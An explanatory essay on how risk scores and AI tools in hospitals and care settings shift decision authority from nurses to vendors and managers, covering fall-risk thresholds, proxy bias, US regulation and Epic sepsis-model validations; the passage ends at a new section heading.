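# How AI tools change who decides in health and long-term care, and whether staff and patients can contest it

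## What it means to decide, and to contest a decision, in health care

Hospitals, insurers, home-care programmes and nursing homes use software to help settle questions about care, such as which patient a nurse should see first, whether an insurer will pay for another week of rehabilitation, and how many hours of help a person gets at home. Some of this software is artificial intelligence in the current sense, a model trained on past records or on large bodies of text. Some of it is a points table that a committee drew up by hand and that now runs inside the electronic record. Either kind can change who settles the question. Decision authority is the power to settle a clinical or care question so that others act on the answer. A nurse has it when colleagues carry out her plan for a patient, and an insurer has it when its refusal to pay ends a treatment. This authority can pass from one person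 to another without any change in job titles or in who signs.

### One decision and its chain

Fall prevention in hospitals is a simple example. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used checklist, the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool. Every shift, a nurse enters data for 18 yes-or-no items on the patient's age, cognition, bladder and bowel function, past falls, equipment, medication and mobility. The answers add up to a score, which is compared with thresholds, the scores at which a system raises an alert or triggers an action. A patient who scores below 6 counts as low risk, from 6 to 13 as moderate, and above 13 as high. A hospital can attach a default to each category, meaning what happens if nobody intervenes, such as an alarm that sounds when the patient leaves the bed.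 The nurse signs off by recording which of 30 standard measures the patient will get. The consequences for the patient can be serious, since the measures include constant observation and physical restraint in bed.

Authority can move at any link in this chain, even before the nurse answers the first item, because somebody has already chosen to use a score. NICE's *Falls* (2025), a guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, recommends that staff not use prediction tools to estimate a person's risk of falling, and that they instead offer older people in hospital and residential care a full individual assessment. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials that support this advice, since falls did not increase when wards stopped scoring patients' risk.

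Whoever sets the points in a risk score helps decide which patients count as high-risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues recalculated the Johns Hopkins points from the records of three hospitals and kept the cut-offs unchanged. They estimated that the new points would move about 35 more patients a week into the high-risk group. Fewer than 1% of stays included a fall, too few to learn from easily, so the team used stays in which nurses had kept choosing intensive measures as its standard. The new score therefore guides nurses' choices with points based on choices nurses made in the past.

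Setting the threshold involves a value judgement. A lower threshold identifies more of the people who will fall but also puts alarms on more of those who would not, and *Validation and reliability of Falls Risk for Hospitalized Older People (FRHOP)* notes that overestimating risk might limit patients' independence and mobility. It also reports that the US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid have not paid for severe injuries from inpatient falls since October 2008, which gives hospitals a financial reason to prefer overestimating risk to underestimating it. Often, no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying this judgement in public. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls a consequential choice of this kind, whether about purpose, threshold, population or priority, an unclaimed decision.

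### Formal and real authority

The nurse at the end of the chain still signs, and economists have studied in other organisations how much a person in her position decides by signing. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability only through more effort. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior does better to approve an informed subordinate's proposal than to guess, because a guess could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, although the superior could overrule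 him in every one of them. Overload and urgency both lower E, which raises this share.

A nurse using a risk score is like the superior in the model, and the score is like the subordinate. She has time to check the score against what she sees when she has few patients, but when she has many she accepts it, and given what she knows at that moment she may be right to. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The analogy is loose because a score, unlike the subordinate in the model, has no preferences of its own. The preferences that matter are those of the vendor who chose what the score predicts and the manager who chose the threshold.

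Research on AI at work has paid little attention to who makes decisions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on the design of workplaces around AI and other new technology and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

### Kinds of tool

A rule-based score follows a fixed list written by people, and anyone with the list can calculate it by hand. A machine-learned prediction gets its weights from past records. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (Mordiffi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at a Singapore hospital where nurses screen for fall risk with a four-item checklist covering confusion, dizziness, altered elimination and difficulty moving. The team trained a model on diagnoses, medicines, surgery and demographics, then tested both tools on 978 later patients, of whom 163 fell.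 The model was better overall at separating patients who fell from those who did not, scoring 0.79 against the checklist's 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it identified only 46% of the patients who fell, compared with 58% for the checklist. It correctly cleared 86% of the patients who did not fall, compared with 72% for the checklist. In this group, the model therefore missed about 20 more patients who fell but wrongly flagged about 114 fewer who did not. Which tool is better depends on how a hospital weighs missed falls against false alarms.

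A nurse who doubts the checklist's result can go back over the four answers and find the one she would change, but she has no similar way to question the result of a model that draws on hundreds of diagnoses and medicines.

Generative models produce new text, such as a draft note or an answer to a clinical question. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* lists conversational systems used in basic disease assessment, complex diagnosis and the planning of operations. Finally, some systems act alone, and their output takes effect without a person acting on it. Any of the other kinds of tool can fall into this last category, because it is defined by where an organisation has placed the tool rather than by how the tool works. For example, an organisation may let a simple points table cut off a service but leave doctors free to ignore an advanced language model.

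### Assistant, arbiter, manager

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) also studied placement. They interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used decision software, and asked who issued the consequential decision, who could influence it and who had to answer for it. They distinguished three roles for the software. An assistant supports a worker who keeps the final decision, and questioning its output is part of the job. An arbiter issues the decision itself and leaves the worker to explain it. Bank staff, for example, passed on loan refusals whose reasons they could not see, and had few ways to record that a bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster. A manager sets what workers are expected to do. Its output may formally be only a recommendation, but workers have to justify departing from it and not following it. A recruiting director in the study said that "choosing something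 else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the resulting problem, in which a worker stays answerable for an outcome that a system has partly or wholly decided. It was clearest among the bank staff, who dealt with customers after the system had refused their loans.

It is uncertain how far this applies to health care. Only six of the 16 interviewees worked there, all of them physicians, including two radiologists, and all six described the assistant role. The arbiters came from finance, and the managers from shift scheduling, hiring, marketing and supply chains. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that role and industry coincide in their sample, so the interviews cannot separate their effects. The interviewees included no nurses, care assistants or patients. The three roles are a useful hypothesis for most of the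 health and long-term care workforce, but these interviews do not test it.

### Ways to disagree

Contestability is the ability to challenge a consequential decision and have it properly reconsidered. Staff can do this by overriding a system's output, which means replacing it or setting it aside at the time of the decision. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find three proposals in the literature for a clinician who disagrees with an AI system: defer to it, overrule it, or bring in a second human opinion. After a decision is made, people can appeal by asking someone with the power to change it to reconsider.

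People can also disagree without reopening a particular decision. Exit means having a practical way to get care that doesn't involve the AI tool. Voice means having a say in whether and how an organisation uses the tool, including its purpose and thresholds. Having one of these options does not guarantee the others. As Liu and Liu point out, a patient can challenge a decision without having any influence over policy, or decline an AI tool in the consulting room and still wait in a referral queue that an AI system manages. Holm (2024), a bioethicist, argues in lecture slides that patients need several rights together, namely to know that AI was involved, to contest effectively, to get a second opinion, and to refuse AI and receive human-only care.

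What does "effectively" require? Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from European data-protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and argue that the bare right is empty. Saying "I disagree" gets a patient nowhere without information to build an objection on. They set out four things a patient should be able to contest, with 13 pieces of information that this would take:

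- Data: what types of personal data the system used and where they came from.
- Bias: what data the developers trained it on, who labelled those data, and what tests for bias it went through.
- Performance: how accurate it is and how anyone established that, which indicators drove this diagnosis, what the alternatives were, and what would lead to a reconsideration.
- Division of labour: what the system did, what the health professionals did, and who is responsible.

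Most patients will never ask for all this, and Ploug and Holm do not want clinicians to recite it. Under their scheme, clinicians must always tell a patient when a professional has used AI advice, but they need to provide the rest only on request. The scheme does not require anyone to trace the model's calculations step by step, so it does not rule out complex models. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) add that the usual technical explanations would often not answer patients' questions anyway. These explanations mostly show which features matter to a system in general, whereas a patient is more likely to ask why the doctor followed the advice or what else the doctor considered.

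The scheme has a limit that matters outside the clinic. Ploug and Holm wrote it for diagnosis, where they take everyone to be acting in the patient's interest, and they allow that stronger requirements could be justified where interests conflict. An insurer deciding whether to pay is such a case. And information alone does not oblige anybody to reconsider. Liu and Liu go further here, asking for a review that a named person or body outside the team running the tool can set off. Drawing these proposals together, and adding what a worker or a dependent resident would need, gives a working list of six conditions for contesting:

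- Notice, because people cannot challenge a tool they do not know about.
- Reasons, because an objection needs a target, such as a wrong entry or a threshold that does not fit the case.
- Standing, a recognised right to bring the challenge, because without it nobody has to answer.
- A reviewer with power to change the result, because a hearing before anyone else leaves the decision as it was.
- Enough time, because a reversal does little for a patient who has already gone without the care.
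- Protection from reprisal, because a nurse who fears for her job, or a resident who relies on staff for every meal, has good reason to keep quiet.

### The same score used three ways

Suppose a man of 80 scores 14 on a fall-risk checklist, one point into the high-risk category, and the hospital links that category to a bed-exit alarm. His nurse has watched him walk to the bathroom and thinks he is steady. She expects the alarm to keep him awake. Her doubts are reasonable. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, ran a randomised trial on 18 Melbourne wards and found that reducing alarm use did not increase falls by more than a margin hospital representatives had agreed beforehand, though the result only just met that test. The effect of eliminating alarms on falls was uncertain, but patients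 on the wards that eliminated them reported less disturbed sleep.

If the score is advice, the nurse reads it, weighs it against what she has seen and leaves the alarm off. She has both formal and real authority, and the tool assists her.

Suppose the hospital makes the alarm the default and requires a written reason for leaving it off. The nurse can still decide for herself, and on a quiet shift she does. On a busy night she fits the alarm, because leaving it off means writing a justification that a supervisor may query. Some of the real authority has shifted to the manager who wrote the rule. How much depends on workload and on how supervisors treat departures from the default. A default can also discourage alarms. In the Melbourne trial, some wards required the nurse unit manager's permission before anyone used one. Staff could still use an alarm where they judged it essential for safety,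 and on the wards that were meant to eliminate alarms, some remained in use in 16 of 45 monthly records.

In the third version the score is binding, as is the output of the government algorithm that sets home-care funding in Australia. The patient scores 14, so the alarm goes on, and the nurse can no longer cancel it. The people who set the cut-off at 13 and tied the alarm to it made the decision, perhaps years earlier and without having met him. But the patient still asks the nurse why he can't get up without setting off an alarm, and her name is on the chart. She can press for a different cut-off if the hospital gives nurses a say in it, and he can appeal if somebody tells him that the alarm is on because of a score.

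## Choices that vendors and managers make before a tool reaches the ward

Before the 80-year-old arrived, other people had chosen the cut-off that put an alarm on his bed. They had also decided what the checklist should measure, which records would stand in for it, who would receive the result and what would happen if nobody objected. Vendors make some of these choices and hospital managers make others. A nurse who sees only the words "high risk" has little way of knowing that there were alternatives.

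### What to predict, and what to count as it

Hospital records often lack the outcome a hospital cares about, and they have no field for "need for care" or "urgency". Developers therefore train the model on a proxy, something that is in the records and roughly tracks the outcome they want. For example, the team that recalculated the Johns Hopkins fall score used nurses' past choices in place of falls. The model learns to predict the proxy, so it makes mistakes with patients for whom the proxy and the outcome differ.

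*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of what a model predicts can affect who gets help. The study examined a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to pick patients for a programme of extra help with complex illness. The programme was meant for the people with the greatest health needs, but the vendor had trained the model to predict each patient's cost in the following year. The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for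 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same records and changed only the outcome being predicted. When the model predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group nearly doubled. The commercial score did not use race as an input, and nobody at the hospital had to intend to treat patients differently. Cost is a sensible target for an insurer forecasting its budget. The forecast determined who got help only when managers used it to fill places in a care programme.

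### The threshold as a value judgement

Once a model gives each patient a probability, somebody has to say how high it must be before staff act. Suppose a patient has a probability p of getting dangerously worse, and that early action would help if this is about to happen. Acting rightly brings a benefit B. Acting needlessly does a harm H, which includes side effects, lost sleep and the nurse's time taken from someone else. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worth on average

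p × B − (1 − p) × H

Acting is worthwhile when this is more than zero, that is, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (H + B) > H, so staff should act when

p > H / (H + B)

*Therapeutic Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1975) gives a rule of this form for doctors deciding whether to treat. The model can supply p but not H and B, because weighing a needless alarm against a missed emergency depends on what matters to people.

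Two managers who trust the same model can set different thresholds for acting on its predictions. One thinks a needed action does four times as much good as a needless one does harm, so the harm-to-benefit ratio (H:B) is 1:4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The other puts the ratio at 1:19, which gives a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 30% risk of getting worse, 200 have a 10% risk and 700 have a 2% risk, so on average 64 will get worse. In the last two columns, one needless action counts as a loss of 1.

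| Threshold | Patients acted on | Rightly | Needlessly | Missed | Net value at 1:4 | Net value at 1:19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 34 | +50 | +500 |
| 5% | 300 | 50 | 250 | 14 | −50 | +700 |

Each manager chose the better threshold by their own values, and by the first manager's values the 5% threshold is worse than having no tool. The managers disagree about whether the tool should flag the 200 patients with a 10% risk, and further testing of the model would not settle that. The nurse who answers 250 needless alerts instead of 70 rarely sees the ratio used to set the threshold or learns who chose it.

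The rule also works in reverse, so a hospital that acts at a probability p is behaving as though H/B were p/(1 − p). If patients at a fall-risk cut-off turn out to fall in 2% of stays, the hospital is treating the benefit of a needed measure as 49 times the harm of a needless one. That might be reasonable for non-slip socks, but it is much harder to defend for physical restraint, which is among the measures on the Johns Hopkins list. Strictly, each measure needs its own threshold, and so does each patient, because H is larger for a man who dreads being woken at night than for one who sleeps through anything.

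The rule also assumes that a displayed risk of 20% means that 20 in 100 such patients will have the event. If the vendor built the model on sicker patients, the true figure at this hospital might be 8%. The staff would then be acting on a ratio of about 1:11.5, which nobody chose. A manager who wants the threshold to reflect the hospital's values has to check the model on the hospital's own patients first.

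### Who receives the result, and what happens if nobody acts

The score that Obermeyer's team studied had two cut-offs. Patients in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme. For patients below that level but above the 55th percentile, primary-care doctors were asked to consider whether the programme would suit them. These patients got no extra help unless a doctor acted, and the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the racial gap. Doctors received no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile, so they had no occasion to disagree with the score. Relying on staff to catch a tool's mistakes generally has this weakness, because staff notice a needless alert but can't tell a patient whom the tool has wrongly passed over from any other patient without an alert.

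Whoever chooses who receives an alert also decides whose judgement counts. If a warning of deterioration goes to the bedside nurse, she can weigh it against what she has seen that morning. If it goes straight to a rapid-response team, the team may arrive with its mind made up, though it may also arrive before she would have called it. Either arrangement can be sensible, but managers and software engineers usually choose between them when they install the tool. By the time a nurse finds that the arrangement works badly on her ward, other routines depend on it.

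### Who selects and checks the tools

In US hospitals, the company that supplies the electronic record plays a large part in these choices. The best evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which is sent to hospital chief executives to be answered by whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. About two-thirds used predictive AI. Of these, 74% had models from their record vendor, 68% from another company and 55% from their own staff, and many used more than one source. The last figure probably overstates how much hospitals build themselves, since Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model.

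Hospitals that used Epic, the leading record vendor and the maker of a widely used sepsis model, were about 20 percentage points more likely to have AI than hospitals with other vendors, after allowing for size, finances and other differences. This suggests that hospitals are more likely to adopt a tool already built into their record system than one a ward might have asked for, but it does not prove that vendors decide what hospitals adopt.

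Many hospitals use predictive models that they have not checked for accuracy or bias. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), a University of Minnesota account of research led by Paige Nong, reports that 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models and had more money were more likely to check them. Nong warned that rural and poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" products that may have been designed for very different patients. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists her team's possible explanations for skipping checks, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires them.

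Checks for accuracy and bias were more common a year later. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 82% of hospitals checked for accuracy and 74% for bias, but those figures include hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. The share that had checked most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of their models after installation.

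These numbers are hard to interpret because only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024 and a "yes" could mean very different amounts of work. The analysts weighted for hospital type, but managers interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply. The question covered checks on the hospital's own data, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains, but set no standard for them. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* covers 25 health-system executives and reports that 92% of their organisations evaluated outside companies' AI before using it. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others ran only a limited pilot.

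### The unclaimed decision

Liu and Liu argue that even if a hospital does all of this well, it would still leave one decision that nobody has to justify to patients. Their example is software that sorts referrals by urgency. A regulator may have established that it is accurate enough for its stated use, and the hospital's committee that it is lawful, secure and fits the workflow. A specialist then uses professional judgement on the patients who reach the top of the list. Each has approved a part, but none has had to explain to the people waiting why "urgent" means, say, risk of death and not pain or inability to work. Liu and Liu maintain that further approvals of the same kind would leave that choice of definition unclaimed, because each approval covers a different question.

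Buying the software from a vendor makes this worse. The hospital answers for the care, but the vendor may control the model's target, its threshold and the timing of its updates. If a nurse objects to the threshold, the hospital can then truthfully say that the vendor chose it, and the vendor that it does not run the hospital.

Hospital managers can fairly reply that AI committees exist to do this work. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI named a dedicated committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it. One such committee, described by the American Hospital Association (2026), requires training, defined performance measures and incident reporting, and re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades. Duke Health has evaluation checkpoints throughout a tool's life, an approach that *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* offers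 as a model for others. Such oversight is a real improvement on a department head buying a product after a sales demonstration, but it is far from universal outside the United States. Writing about health care worldwide, Solaiman (2025) states in *From Bench to Bedside* that most hospitals have no AI committee.

The reply works only if committees take up the questions that Liu and Liu raise, and the surveys cannot show whether they do. A committee can be accountable for evaluating a model and never ask whether 5% or 20% is the right threshold. Three-quarters of hospitals also named more than one responsible body, including department leaders, senior executives and committees on decision support. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where separate teams check one another's work, but each body could equally assume that another has examined the threshold. The committee that the American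 Hospital Association describes also has a fast track for administrative tools that involve no direct decisions about patient care. This saves time, but scheduling software could plausibly pass through it and still change how long a patient waits for a nurse.

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals consult affected patients and staff before setting a tool's purpose and conditions, and publish a short statement of what it optimises and which errors the hospital accepts. For high-impact tools that people cannot avoid, they would give representatives of those affected a formal power to require reconsideration or pause the deployment. Nobody has tested the scheme, and they concede that it could delay useful tools and favour large organisations that can afford the process. The published statement seems the cheapest part and the most useful to a nurse, who could point to it when the alerts on her ward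 do not match the hospital's stated aims.

### What US rules require, and what is being removed

Hospitals need information from vendors to do any of this, and federal rules on what vendors must supply are about to loosen. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the certification programme voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The US health department said the certification programme reached more than 96% of hospitals (HHS, 2023).

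The HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, used this reach to make decision-support tools more transparent. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 items of information available, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. The cards were meant for the software's users, and only a limited set of those users according to Healthcare Dive, so patients' rights to be told about AI depend on other laws.

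HTI-5, which ONC published on 28 October 2026, removes both the cards and the duty to manage risks from 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the device regulator and the federal rule against discrimination. The point about clinicians is believable, since a nurse with a deteriorating patient does not stop to read about training data. But a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards are read mainly by the people who buy tools and monitor their safety, who make the choices discussed in this section. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

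Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Liu and Liu would add notice of significant changes, access to audit logs and evidence on subgroups of patients, and the right to pause a tool or go back to an earlier version. A large hospital system can probably get such terms. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to read the information. Cheaper software may not make up for this, because ONC's own analysis assumes that vendors will put their savings into new products and not directly into lower prices, as Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosure duties.

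The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews only some of these tools. A 2016 law exempts hospital administration software. It also exempts decision support for professionals if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the second exemption narrowly and expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under its looser guidance of January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

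The exemption from FDA review rests on the professional's opportunity to check. Aghion and Tirole would call this formal authority, and a nurse with eight patients has it even without ten minutes to use it. A hospital would not always learn much more from FDA review. Liu and Liu cite an examination of 903 AI devices, of which 505 (about 56%) had a reported study of clinical performance. Only 12 of those studies were randomised.

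Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule under the section applies to the hospital or insurer using a tool, not to the vendor, and covers paper checklists as well as AI. Since May 2025 these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty covers, for example, a fall-risk checklist that gives points for age. When the health department judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination. From 28 December, the certification rule will no longer require developers to give hospitals such information.

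The duty to search also doesn't cover every tool that can discriminate. The cost-based score in Obermeyer's study left race out, so a hospital searching its tools for variables that measure race could miss it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the score, but somebody would first have to notice which patients were missing from the programme.

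## Alerts and risk scores at the hospital bedside

Bedside staff encounter the choices of vendors and managers mostly as alerts. Many hospitals run software that checks patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or other dangerous deterioration. Sepsis is hard to diagnose and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want warnings. They usually also tell staff how to respond to an alert, and a nurse's freedom to disagree depends heavily on what those instructions require.

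### How a score becomes an order

The route from a patient's record to an order generally has six steps:

1. Record data. The software reads vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other entries in the patient's record. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how Duke University Hospital's system, Sepsis Watch, collects new entries every five minutes.
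2. Score. A points table or a machine-learned model turns the entries into an estimate of risk. Epic's sepsis model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.
3. Alert. A score above the threshold sends a message to whomever the hospital has chosen. The emergency department in *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* paged the clinician who places orders and the supervising doctor. It left out the bedside nurses, although it thought alerting them would be valuable, because they did not carry pagers.
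4. Protocol. The hospital attaches actions to the alert. For sepsis these usually form a "bundle" of blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, with deadlines.
5. Required response. Somebody has to react within a set time. Under the protocol in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, the nurse has five minutes to assess the patient and notify the team, whose core members must reach the bedside within 15.
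6. Audit. Managers check afterwards what staff did. The same protocol makes staff record when the alert arrived, when the nurse finished her assessment and when she told the doctor. In the US, a Medicare measure called SEP-1 tracks whether hospitals complete the 3-hour and 6-hour bundles. Duke's poor results on it were part of the background to Sepsis Watch.

Without an alert, a nurse who thinks a patient does not have sepsis needs no special reason to leave out the blood tests. At the fifth step, the protocol requires a response, so if she leaves them out she departs from an instruction, and an audit may pick that up. Duke placed this requirement later in its process. No patient goes on the Sepsis Watch treatment list until the senior emergency doctor has reviewed the case and agreed, so a doctor who disagrees can turn down the suggestion without breaking a rule. Once the doctor agrees,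 a nurse tracks each item of the bundle and follows up on any that are missing.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, comparing the model's scores with which patients had developed sepsis, as defined by criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. Epic's own documents and related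 studies had put that score between 0.76 and 0.83.

Michigan had picked a threshold within the range Epic suggested, and at that setting the model identified 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. In 1,000 admissions, about 66 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them and miss 44. It would also flag 158 patients without sepsis, about seven for every correct alert. Staff may well have recognised many of the 44 without help, so the hospital did not necessarily miss them. The study measured only how well the model predicted sepsis, so it cannot show whether the alerts helped or harmed anyone.

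Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise and not very meaningful clinically.

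The timing of the alerts was a more serious problem. The first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. An alert like this may look accurate in a retrospective study while flagging infections the doctor already suspects.

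Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version did better than the first at all four, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that uses another's cut-off could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects. Staff would also have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

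In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, without showing its scores to anyone. The scores therefore could not have influenced the care that the researchers later used to identify sepsis. The model scored 0.89 on the definition used to train it. This result did not change when the researchers ignored every score after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they ignored every score after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore still depended on scores produced after a clinician had started to worry.

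The published rates give these approximate counts per 1,000 hospital visits:

| Evaluation | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | Flagged without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 158 |
| Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Version 2, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 29 | 24 | 5 | 187 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The researchers used different definitions of sepsis, and the later studies included emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Those later studies also chose their cut-offs from their results, whereas the first row uses a cut-off that was already in use on the wards. The second row leaves out about 18 patients per 1,000 who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before staff had the blood count that the model needs. Even so, the new version seems to find a much larger share of cases with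 a similar level of false alarms. A nurse's quick look at a wrongly flagged patient does very little harm, but needless blood tests and intravenous fluids can do more.

Epic told Scientific American for *AI enters the exam room* that studies in clinical settings had found the sepsis model improved outcomes, and that the second version performed better. The 2026 evaluations support the claim that the second version is better, but neither measured whether fewer patients died. The first version was also still in wide use long after the second came out. As of August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations on the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the second.

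### Disagreement at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the software had not taken the leukaemia into account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account to the *Wall Street Journal*. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol when the system flagged a patient, that she needed a doctor's approval to depart from it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, although this put the patient at risk of infection and could add to his costs. The blood test was negative. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* identifies the tool as Epic's model.

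UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that alerts are a starting point, that steps such as drawing blood are "recommended but not required", and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. It also said that a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol does not suit her patient should use her judgement and contact the doctor.

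The two accounts conflict on whether the protocol binds nurses and on the risk of discipline. They agree that a nurse should speak to a doctor before skipping the blood test but can draw the blood without consulting anyone. A good argument for this arrangement is that a patient could die if a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, and a second opinion guards against that. But it also makes following an alert easier than overriding it on a busy shift, even if the hospital's more permissive account is right. Neither side offered a count of how often nurses departed from alerts and what happened to those nurses afterwards, which would help to settle which account fits ordinary practice.

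UC Davis nurses had an earlier chance to object to another tool, BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced it. She told Scientific American that nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts and got few clear answers. The alerts reported changes in vital signs without identifying what was wrong. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The contract let nurses raise concerns, but the hospital kept the power to decide, and it did not say in its explanation whether their objections played a part.

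### The nurse who refused

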